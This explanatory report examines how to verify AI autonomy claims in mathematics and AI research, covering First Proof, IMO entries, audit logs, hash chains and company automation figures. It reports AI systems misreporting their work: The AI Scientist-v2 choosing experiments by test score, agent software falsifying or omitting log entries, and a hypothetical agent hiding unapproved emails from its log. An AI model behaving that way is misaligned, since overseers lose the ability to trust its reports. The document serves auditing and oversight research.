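*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) partly solved this problem with ten questions from its organisers' own research, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. The organisers had solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had never published the answers. They released the questions on 5 February 2026, posted encrypted answers, and made the answers readable on 13 February. Anyone could take part with any AI system. The organisers said participants should ideally share a complete transcript, but they didn't require it.

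Google DeepMind and OpenAI both entered, with very different amounts of human involvement.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Aletheia with two versions of Gemini | A model still in training |
| Human input during attempts | Unmodified problems and a fixed checking prompt | Suggestions to retry strategies and requests to clarify proofs |
| Attempts per problem | Two | "A few" for some problems |
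| Who chose the answer | People, using their expertise | People, for some problems |
| Problems probably solved | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 | 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 |

DeepMind's team set itself strict rules. It prompted a Gemini model to judge each answer and produce a finished document, so that nobody would need to reformat it. The model rejected one answer and automatically revised two others. Staff didn't ask Aletheia to explain anything, even when they had trouble following a proof. They emailed the results to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline.

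Feng and colleagues say this guaranteed autonomy "in the strictest sense" while Aletheia was generating solutions. But they warn that letting experts choose among many attempts offers "a potentially huge performance advantage", although they saw nothing in the rules against it.

OpenAI was open about its looser process. Its staff made suggestions, selected answers, and arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. They later published examples of prompts intended to "simulate" their manual interactions. These examples illustrate the kind of help staff gave, but readers would need a transcript to count the original messages or see which ones came before a breakthrough.

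The scores of six and five therefore don't show which system needed less help to reach the same standard. OpenAI probably solved Problems 4 and 6, on which Aletheia gave no answer. Its model may have been better at those problems, or it may have solved them because of the suggestions and extra attempts.

Armstrong, Kempe and Munos reported in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that they had "AI-solved" two problems, pending further checks, and gave "One prompt isn't enough" as a lesson.

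The teams all had the same questions and deadline, and no answers had been published, but each team chose its own model, computing budget, number of attempts and amount of human help. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers sometimes found it hard to tell how much the AI had done on its own and how much mathematicians had guided it.

### Later rounds

The organisers ran the second round themselves and accepted four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. A harness is software that organises repeated calls to a language model, for example to draft a proof and then check it. Each system received ten new problems in one batch, had up to 24 hours to solve them, and could not interact with anyone. The organisers ran each system on a fresh cloud computer and recorded its output. At least two expert referees graded each solution without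 knowing which system had produced it.

Abouzaid and colleagues describe autonomy as "Not verified" in the first round and "Near-guaranteed" in the second. In the second round, the organisers still tried to fix minor formatting errors that stopped documents from compiling, but this is very unlikely to have affected the mathematics.

They also ran an informal experiment in which the public could try other problems. They asked participants for a complete transcript showing the human involvement and a record of the resources used, such as the number or cost of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). This information would have made the February entries much easier to compare.

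The third round took place in October 2026, with proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight. First Proof (2026) reports that five systems each had 24 hours and no human input. Wrong answers now cost points, to encourage systems to give no answer when they couldn't find a good one. Jiang and colleagues list the number of problems each system passed, using a threshold of 0.5 for the referees' average correctness score:

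| System | Developer | Problems passed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | 3 |
| Humanize, using the open-weight model Kimi K3 | Team led by Zhengyang Zhang | 0 |

Every system had an intervention count of zero during the test, so human help during the run can't explain the differences in scores, but differences in setup might. ProofCouncil uses GPT-6 Astra as one of its models and solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, presumably partly because of the work its eight developers put into the harness. ProofCouncil also used more computing, and its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra's. Neither figure includes the developers' time.

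Comparisons between rounds need more care. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second round. This probably reflects real progress, because the newer problems allowed longer proofs. But Jiang and colleagues rightly warn against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because the problems and scoring changed. With ten problems per round, a slightly easier selection could also explain a gain of one or two problems.

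Running an old round again is riskier still. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that its system, Ansatz, passed all ten second-round problems and compares this with the official results. The organisers had released the problems and solutions together, so outsiders could only test their systems after the answers were public. The grading also differed. An AI verifier accepted nine of the proofs and the tenth pass was for a partial result, so human referees might have been stricter.

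The organisers plan a fourth round for January 2027. Their approach works well for measuring what systems can do alone on well-defined questions. It can't measure how much help a system needs in a normal project, because it forbids help and people still choose all the questions.

### Ten thousand agents and an unknown amount of human work

For the largest projects, the machine's work is often far better documented than the people's. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. They proved that the standard equations for fluid flow allow speeds to grow without limit in a finite time, even when the motion starts smoothly.

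OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives impressive totals:

| | Navier–Stokes | All problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working at once | About 10,000 in the successful group | Not stated |
| Time from first launch to proof | About 88 hours | – |
| Messages sent by agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Tokens produced | About 130 billion | About 300 billion |
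| Human interventions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human hours | Not stated | Not stated |

Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check a formal version in Lean. OpenAI executives said on a call with reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI's totals usefully include the other problems, so readers can see that Navier–Stokes took less than half of the tokens. Reports of successes often omit such information. But the count of 2.7 million messages among agents doesn't measure how many messages people sent.

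OpenAI's description of the project does mention a good deal of human direction:

- Staff chose the problems, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems.
- They asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that they can break down.
- When agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
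- They switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the project.
- They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's Codex to combine the most useful insights and pass them on. The successful group received this guidance.

The follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so the mathematical ideas may well have come entirely from the AI. People still decided where to use the computing power and which results to share. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both "autonomous" and under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions seem fair, but readers can't tell whether the mathematicians sent ten messages or a thousand.

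With this many agents, the intervention rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per clock hour or per agent-hour. Suppose that people intervened 100 times in the 88 hours. That would be about 114 interventions per 100 clock hours. If all 10,000 agents had worked the full 88 hours, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, and the same human work would give a rate of about 0.01 per 100 agent-hours. Such projects also need a rule for whether one instruction sent to 10,000 agents counts once or 10,000 times. Counting it once seems right, since a person made one decision.

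OpenAI could probably supply the missing count. It says it offered two mathematicians working on a related problem access to all the prompts it had used, so it evidently kept them. Sorting the human prompts by type and estimating staff hours would take very little effort compared with the rest of the project.

### What two reports must share

A difference between two intervention counts is meaningful only if both reports share at least these five things:

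- **Task:** the same problems, or random samples from the same pool, with no answers available to either system
- **Standard of success:** the same kind of grading, applied equally strictly
- **Boundaries:** the same start and end of the run, so that preparing the problem and editing the output fall into the same categories
- **Counting rule:** the same types of intervention, with the same treatment of automated messages and groups of agents
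- **Attempts and selection:** the same number of attempts and the same rule for choosing among them

The same people should apply the counting rule to both logs if possible. The two coders in Ding and colleagues' audit agreed on the automation level of only half the systems they both graded. If each team counts its own interventions, differences in how they count could easily be larger than the differences between their systems.

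Setup, machine time and human expertise don't have to match, but both reports need to state them in the same terms. They should give setup as hours of reusable and task-specific work, with the number of runs so far, and machine time as elapsed hours, with the number of agents and the point at which counting stopped. For expertise, a short description such as "two specialists in the field" would be enough.

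The February entries from DeepMind and OpenAI involved the same task but followed different rules on attempts and human help. The October entries come much closer to meeting all five conditions. Companies' wider claims about AI's current share of their research rarely involve a shared task.

Two reports that don't meet these conditions can sometimes still be compared cautiously. If one system solved a harder problem with less setup, fewer interventions of every type and less expert help, it needed less human work however a reader weighs these factors. Readers can't draw this conclusion about X or Y, even if both did the same task, because X had fewer interventions but Y had less setup. Readers would have to weigh hours of preparation against hours of correction, which they can do only if both teams publish the two figures separately.

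## How can an outsider check an autonomy statement?

A team can publish full figures for setup and interventions, but readers still have to trust them. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. OpenAI said it tested its model under the students' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Three former medallists graded each proof independently, as Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reported.

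The graders could judge whether the proofs were correct, but not how OpenAI had produced them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, as saying that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including the computing power they used and "whether there was any human involvement". The organisers had nothing to check because the companies had tested unreleased models in private.

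The 2026 contest had stricter rules. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to answer by a deadline. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu, which reported a perfect score, said the test strictly forbade human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the answers. A ban makes secret help a clear breach of the rules, but enforcing the ban requires someone to watch the runs.

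### Why a log can't prove that nobody helped

One genuine log entry showing that a researcher sent the system a hint is enough to refute the statement "nobody intervened during the run", even if half the log is missing. Confirming the statement is much harder, because a log without human messages looks the same whether nobody helped or somebody left the help out of the log.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a version of this for claims that businesses make about their AI agents, such as "a person approves every external email". The proof compares two possible histories. In one, a person approves every external email. In the other, the agent also sends one without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is the same in both cases, so someone who reads only the log cannot reliably confirm the claim.

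Zhao assumes that the party under audit may omit actions but never invents them. The assumption fits a team that wants its system to look autonomous. But some authors have reason to exaggerate their own part, for example to qualify for authorship. A logged intervention is therefore better evidence if the log also contains the system's reply.

An idea from a conversation over lunch can change a run only if somebody then sends a message, edits a file, or stops or restarts a job. Outsiders therefore need a complete record of these actions, preferably kept by someone outside the team, but not of every conversation. Even a complete record would not cover help during setup or the choice among finished outputs.

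It also helps if the statement is specific enough to check. Zhao wants each claim to name the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. An autonomy statement in this style might say:

> Between 09:00 on Monday and 17:00 on Thursday, nobody sent the system a message or changed a file in its workspace. Our university's computing centre kept the access log, and the model's provider kept a copy of every request. Any login or request that our published code cannot account for would make this statement false.

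An auditor could then find the statement contradicted, supported or undecidable. Zhao wants auditors who find it undecidable to name the missing record, so that the team knows what to keep next time.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) makes a claim that is much harder to check. It describes a research agent with an autonomous mode in which "Nothing between the goal and the report requires a human." This describes the system's design, and a person could still intervene in a run that doesn't require it. The system saves its files and events for audit in its own run directory, so an auditor would depend on records the system wrote.

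### Six means of checking

The table lists the main means of checking, roughly from weakest to strongest. They solve different problems, so a team can usefully combine them.

| Means | What it can establish | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts and outputs | What people and the AI wrote in those exchanges | A few hours of work | The team leaves out revealing exchanges |
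| Full execution trace | What the system did at each step of a run | Storage and a lot of reading | People help outside the trace, or somebody alters it |
| Timestamps and hash chain | That nobody changed the record after a certain date | Very little | The record was false or incomplete from the start |
| Preregistered protocol | That the team fixed its plan in advance | Less freedom to change course | The team made secret attempts first |
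| Rerun by others | That the system can succeed without help | Computing time and access to the system | The rerun fails by chance, or the model is no longer available |
| Run by an independent party | That nobody helped during that run | Months of organising | The help was in the setup, or came through the company's servers |

### Published prompts and full traces

Publishing prompts and outputs lets readers look for hints themselves. Anyone can read the three queries behind DeepMind's eigenweights paper and see that none suggests a method. But published prompts don't show how many other conversations there were, or whether someone used one to work out what to ask.

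A full execution trace includes a run's failures, so it leaves less room for selective reporting. Fewer than half of the systems in Ding and colleagues' audit had released traces or even random seeds.

The best evidence of what traces add comes from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They looked for hidden faults in two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. To make sure the underlying models hadn't already seen the task in training, they invented one. The system had to build a program that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. They tested for four faults:

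- choosing unsuitable benchmarks, such as easy ones
- letting test data leak into training
- reporting only the measures that look good
- trying several methods on the test data and keeping the best

For the last of these, they took sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 chose that experiment in 49% of trials, compared with none before the change. This is a serious fault because a test score used to choose an experiment is no longer a fair test of it, and readers couldn't detect the problem from a paper that reported only the chosen experiment.

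Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect such faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 research projects, half with the fault and half without. When a fault was rare or absent, they planted it by hand. To plant data leakage, for example, they changed the system's code and edited the logs to match. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each project had the fault, using either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

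| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone was almost no help. Adding logs and code raised the F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed faults and false alarms.

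Even then, the auditor missed about 22% of the faults and flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 10 out of 100 papers had a certain fault, the auditor would flag about 35 papers, and only about 8 of those would have the fault. Somebody would have to investigate each flagged paper, and Library Learning Space (2026) reports Shah as saying that the faults took a lot of sleuthing to find. Newer models would probably make better auditors, but they would still need the logs, because papers often leave out the evidence.

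An auditor can use a trace of every experiment to detect some human help. Comparing what a team reported with everything the system produced can expose selective reporting, whether a person or a program chose what to report. The trace should also contain any messages people typed into the system during the run.

But human help may leave no evidence. The faults in this study were things the systems did, so they showed up in the code or logs, and the team edited the logs to make sure the planted leaks showed up. A researcher who works out the main idea and puts it in the starting instructions leaves no error for an auditor to find. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs. Their result is a good reason to publish complete logs, but it doesn't show that an auditor could catch a team that hides the help it gave.

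Readers are also poor at noticing when somebody has altered a log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed, changed or added one item in each of 115 logs of AI coding agents at work. One AI reader identified 49% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

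### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable without relying on a reader's judgment. It works as follows:

1. A mathematical function turns any text into a short string called a hash, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same one.
2. The software writes the first log entry and computes its hash.
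3. It copies that hash into the second entry, then computes the hash of the second entry with the copied hash included.
4. It does the same for every later entry, so the latest hash depends on everything before it.
5. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to somebody outside the team, such as a timestamping service.

Suppose the lead researcher in the arithmetic project later deletes Tuesday morning's question about duplicates. Every hash from that point on changes, and the last one no longer matches the hash deposited on Tuesday evening. Without step 5, the researcher could recompute the whole chain from the edited log, and it would pass every check.

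The deposit also proves that the record existed by a certain date, without revealing its contents. The First Proof organisers, Abouzaid and colleagues, similarly posted encrypted answers in advance.

Keeping a log that outsiders can check takes little time, storage or money. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that logs each action by an AI agent, with a field for whether a person approved it and what that person saw. It adds about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. Depositing hashes on a public blockchain costs $2.30 for 100,000 events, so covering the 13,679 tool calls in the MatHarness project would have cost about 30 cents. In tests, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry.

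However, Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for a complete record, because their system can protect only the events that reach the recorder, which excludes phone calls. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a similar system that is also meant only to show whether selected records have changed.

Discarded runs can also go unnoticed. If a team starts a new chain for each of 64 runs and publishes one, that chain will be flawless and readers won't know about the other 63. Depositing a hash in a public register at the start of every run would let outsiders count the runs. Certificate Transparency is a good precedent. Its public logs record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same kind of log to the actions of AI agents.

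A log can pass a hash-chain check even if it was inaccurate when it was written. Dai and colleagues made one coding agent's software falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 logs passed the software's own hash-chain check.

### Records from a second source

An outsider can catch a log that was false from the start only by comparing it with a separate record. Dai and colleagues examined 16 software frameworks for running AI agents and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the software wrote about its own work.

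They therefore built a separate ledger outside the agent's software. It logs every request to the model, every reply, every process started and every file changed. A program then compares the ledger with the agent's log. An entry found only in the ledger is an omission, and one found only in the agent's log is an invention or a change.

In the main test, which used rules fixed before the runs, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations. It found no invented content in any of the 84 unaltered logs. It also exposed gaps that nobody had planted in the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, which had left out some of the model's requests in 19 of 28 runs. The model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the test matched the ledger exactly.

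Dai and colleagues didn't test for human help, and their runs lasted at most seven minutes, but the method should also be useful for detecting it. A ledger of requests would contain any hint sent to the model during a run. It wouldn't show whether a person or a program wrote the hint, so an auditor would have to look for text that the published code couldn't have produced. If someone edited a results file by hand, the ledger would show a change with no matching request from the model.

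If a university team uses a commercial model, the provider's copy of the records is a convenient independent record of what the team did. It is much less useful when the provider makes the claim itself. OpenAI, for example, keeps the records of its own models, so they can't independently confirm what its staff did.

Special hardware could reduce this dependence on the company. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which separate programs record calls to models and tools, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and task handoffs. The programs sign each entry with keys held in a protected part of the computer. Entries in each channel are numbered, so removing one leaves a gap in the sequence. The design covers only these channels, so it does not record conversations between researchers.

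### Preregistered protocols

A preregistered protocol is a dated plan that a team deposits before it starts. For an autonomy claim, the plan should state the problems, the starting instructions, the number of runs, what people may do during them, how the team will count interventions, and how it will choose what to report. If the team planned 64 runs but reports one success in five, readers know to ask about the other 59.

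Dai and colleagues preregistered their study and reported that 45 of the 59 predictions for their later experiments held as written. They also list the predictions that failed, which readers might otherwise never have known about. Eigner and colleagues apply the same principle on a smaller scale by fixing the list of claims before any checking tool runs, so nobody can quietly replace a difficult claim with an easier one.

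Preregistration takes little time, but it makes changing plans more awkward and suits a planned test better than open-ended exploration. A team can keep its plan confidential by depositing only a hash of it and revealing the text later.

A dishonest team could still get around advance registration. It could make 50 secret attempts, find a problem the system can solve, and then register a single "first" attempt. It could also deposit hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the one that matched the results. A public register showing how many sealed plans each team has deposited would expose the extra plans but not the secret attempts. Detecting those would require records from someone else, such as the model's provider.

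### Reruns by others

If outsiders run the same system with the same instructions and it succeeds without help, they know it can do the work alone, but not whether it did so the first time. The rerun may be all that matters for forecasting what AI can do, but it is much weaker evidence for deciding who deserves credit for the original result.

A failed rerun is hard to interpret because these systems behave differently each time. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) identifies this randomness as an obstacle to reproducing results and calls for ways to measure the variation between runs. If a system solves a problem unaided in 10% of runs, five reruns would all fail 59% of the time, so five failures would hardly count against the original claim. If the developers say it succeeds in 90% of runs, two straight failures would cast doubt on that figure, because they would have only a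 1% chance of happening if it were true. Outsiders can't draw either conclusion unless the team reports a success rate.

Reruns also need the original system, and companies can retire commercial models quickly. When Luo and colleagues tested The AI Scientist-v2, Anthropic had already retired the model that normally writes its code, so they substituted one from OpenAI. A rerun may also cost too much in computing, or be unfair because the system could look up a published answer.

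### Runs by an independent party

An independent party can avoid most of these difficulties by running the system on new problems, in a setup where the developers cannot intervene. First Proof's organisers have done this since their second round, which Abouzaid and colleagues prepared, ran and graded from March to June 2026.

An outside party that runs a closed model still can't completely rule out human help, because the requests usually go to the developer's servers, where it can't see what happens. In principle, staff could read a problem as it arrived and send back an answer. This seems very unlikely in a test with a strict deadline and ten hard problems, but it would be impossible with an open-weight model that the organisers ran on their own computers. The only open-weight entry in First Proof's October round solved none of the problems, so for now organisers who want this extra certainty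 would probably have to test a weaker system.

Help could also come through the internet. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that three of the five systems in the October round could search the web. Organisers could log that traffic. Dai and colleagues went further in their main test and blocked every outside connection except the one to the model, which passed through their ledger.

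The bigger limitation is that an independent party has to be there from the start. It can test a system on future problems, but it can't observe the work behind a discovery that a company has already announced.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves open

In mathematics, outsiders can often check a result without trusting anyone's account of how it was produced. When the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem is proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, and Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the main results came with Lean versions. These versions help a great deal because few people could read that many papers.

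Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't show who supplied the ideas. A mathematician might think of the decisive step and type it into a prompt, leaving a model to fill in the details. The resulting Lean file could be identical to one from a project in which the model found that step by itself.

Even comparing the file with a mathematician's earlier notes might not settle the question. Eigner and colleagues point out that Lean will accept a proof of the right theorem even if the argument differs from the one the author intended. An AI that translates a human proof into Lean may therefore replace the argument.

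A dated trace is more useful for questions of credit, because an auditor can search it for the message where the decisive step first appears. If the model wrote that message, the auditor should also read the earlier ones for hints. The trace would still miss a hint that somebody gave in another conversation with the model and then carried over into the starting instructions.

### Trade secrets and confidential review

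Companies have understandable reasons not to publish full traces, which can reveal how an unreleased model behaves, the instructions that make a system work well, or unpublished research. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder does not capture the model's private reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it.

Outsiders most need to see what people contributed, which is often the least secret part of the work. A company could publish its staff's timestamped messages, with any sensitive passages removed, without revealing how its model works. Google DeepMind has already published the prompts and outputs behind its Aletheia papers.

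If even that would reveal too much, the best option is for an outside expert to read the record under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusion. OpenAI took a step toward this when it offered two mathematicians access to its Navier–Stokes prompts.

Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a way to limit what a reviewer sees. The company encrypts each log entry with a separate key and deposits hashes of the log as the log grows. When the reviewer later asks for certain entries, the company hands over only the keys to those entries. The reviewer decrypts them and checks that they match the deposited hashes, so the company can't rewrite an entry after learning that the reviewer wants it.

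The reviewer should choose which log entries to read, rather than the company, and a small sample may not be enough. Suppose a log of 1,000 entries contains five human hints mislabelled as automatic messages. A reviewer who reads 100 entries at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one of them, and would need to read about 370 for a 90% chance. Reading every message sent to the system would be better, because those messages would include any hint sent that way.

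Confidential review still requires readers to trust the reviewer, whom the company may have chosen and paid. The reviewer's report should state who selected the entries, who wrote the records, which period the records cover, and what the company withheld. If nobody outside the company kept a record of the run, "undecidable" may be the only verdict the reviewer can justify, even after finding nothing wrong.

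## Can AI companies' figures on automated research be compared?

Some companies now publish figures that cover thousands of tasks across their whole research operation, instead of a single paper. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (R&D). Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of one class of research tasks without help. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI has automated almost twice as much of its research as Anthropic.

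### Epoch AI's task list and automation levels

Measuring how much research AI does first requires a list of what researchers do. Economists usually take such lists from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks and skills. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that job is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

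The research group Epoch AI drew up a much finer list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), with more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping computer clusters healthy, and keeping a public service reliable. The researchers split a task whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times. They went into more detail on tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree about these.

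They then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. Anthropic and others write these ratings as AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Looks things up, brainstorms or polishes a write-up | The work itself, much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
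| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Direct the AI closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve outputs |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

People can still intervene a great deal at AL4, because the definition sets no limit on course corrections. A task that needed one approval and a task that needed thirty corrections could both be AL4. Even AL5 allows "little" human involvement, so AL5 tasks may still include some interventions.

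Epoch AI's researchers call their ratings "quite subjective" and invite others to find better methods. They also warn that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. For example, people summarise their findings in memos, but AI systems may have other ways to share results.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), published on 17 September, covers how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. One of its figures appears in the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

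In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It didn't work fully autonomously on any part that Anthropic measured.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic assigned the levels. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them in a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific kinds of task. Claude then analyzed how staff and AI carried out each kind, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

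The share of work that Claude leads depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between "collaborates" and "leads". Since over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, 26% was at AL4 and none was at AL5, more than 64% must have been at AL3. If a more generous judge moved a tenth of that work up one level, the share that Claude leads would rise from 26% to about 32%. A modest improvement in the model could also move many borderline tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once. The rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August therefore doesn't mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much.

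A separate judge is better than none, but two versions of Claude may make the same mistakes about what counts as leading. A good test of any such system would be to have staff grade a random sample of tasks and publish how often they agree with the judge. The choice of records could also bias the result. Agents write down nearly everything they do, whereas researchers may settle a project's direction in a conversation, so a sample of documents could miss some of the work in which people matter most.

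Anthropic has published several other percentages about Claude's part in its work. Most of them come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

| Measure | Figure | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% | May |
| Success rate in the most open-ended coding sessions | 76% | May |
| Share of AI R&D that Claude leads | 26% | August |
| Share of measured AI R&D that is fully autonomous | 0% | August |

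All four figures could be accurate, so a journalist could describe the same company's research as almost entirely automated or not automated at all, depending on which figure they chose. Anthropic itself warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI released its figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), a report subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

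| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates differ even more between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

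This measure counts a task as a failure whether the agent abandons it or finishes it after one hint. The 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks counted as failures may therefore include many in which the agent did nearly all the work. Publishing the number of interventions in those tasks would distinguish near misses from complete failures.

In September, OpenAI announced in its first *Research acceleration* report (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim can be true alongside the October success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because "under human direction" allows help that the October measure excludes, and a system that "can" do something needn't do it reliably.

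### Why a share of work and a success rate can't be ranked

Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the R&D work it measured, including tasks people kept for themselves, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of only the tasks in one time band that its agents took on. A company that gives its agents only easy tasks could have a high success rate while people do most of its research.

Suppose two made-up companies each have 100 research tasks of similar difficulty:

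| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 30 | 90 |
| Tasks agents completed unaided | 27 | 41 |
| Success rate | 90% | 46% |
| Share of all tasks completed unaided | 27% | 41% |

Company A's agents are more reliable, but Company B has handed over more of its research. Neither ranking is wrong.

A company needs to know what proportion of tasks it gave to agents to convert their success rate into a share of all tasks. If OpenAI's researchers gave agents half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, the agents completed 23% of all such tasks unaided. If they gave agents nine-tenths, the figure is about 41%.

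Even that wouldn't make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's 26%. Claude can lead a task while people correct its work, but OpenAI wouldn't count a task as unaided if a person made even one correction. Anthropic would have to say how many Claude-led tasks need no correction.

Anthropic's 76% is more comparable to OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic counts a coding session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. But Anthropic sorts sessions by how open-ended the problem is, while OpenAI sorts tasks by how long a person would need, and an open-ended problem doesn't always take longer than a precisely specified one. Anthropic's figure also dates from May, and a Claude model judged the sessions. This evidence therefore doesn't establish whether Anthropic's agents are better than OpenAI's.

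### A table that both companies could fill in

Comparable reports would need one row for each kind of task and the same columns at every company:

| Column | What the company would enter |
|---|---|
| Task | A kind of task from a shared list, such as Epoch AI's |
| Weight | The share of staff time that the task took in a fixed earlier period |
| Handed over | The share of these tasks that people gave to agents |
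| Completed unaided | The share of those tasks that agents finished without intervention |
| Automation levels | The share of these tasks at each level from AL0 to AL5 |
| Interventions | The typical number per task, with the counting rule |
| Judge | Who assigned the levels and successes, and how often a second judge agreed |

The weights are necessary because agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. If a company counts such extra work in its total, the share that AI leads can rise even though people still do everything they did before. Weights from a fixed earlier period prevent this, though the company would have to list new kinds of task separately.

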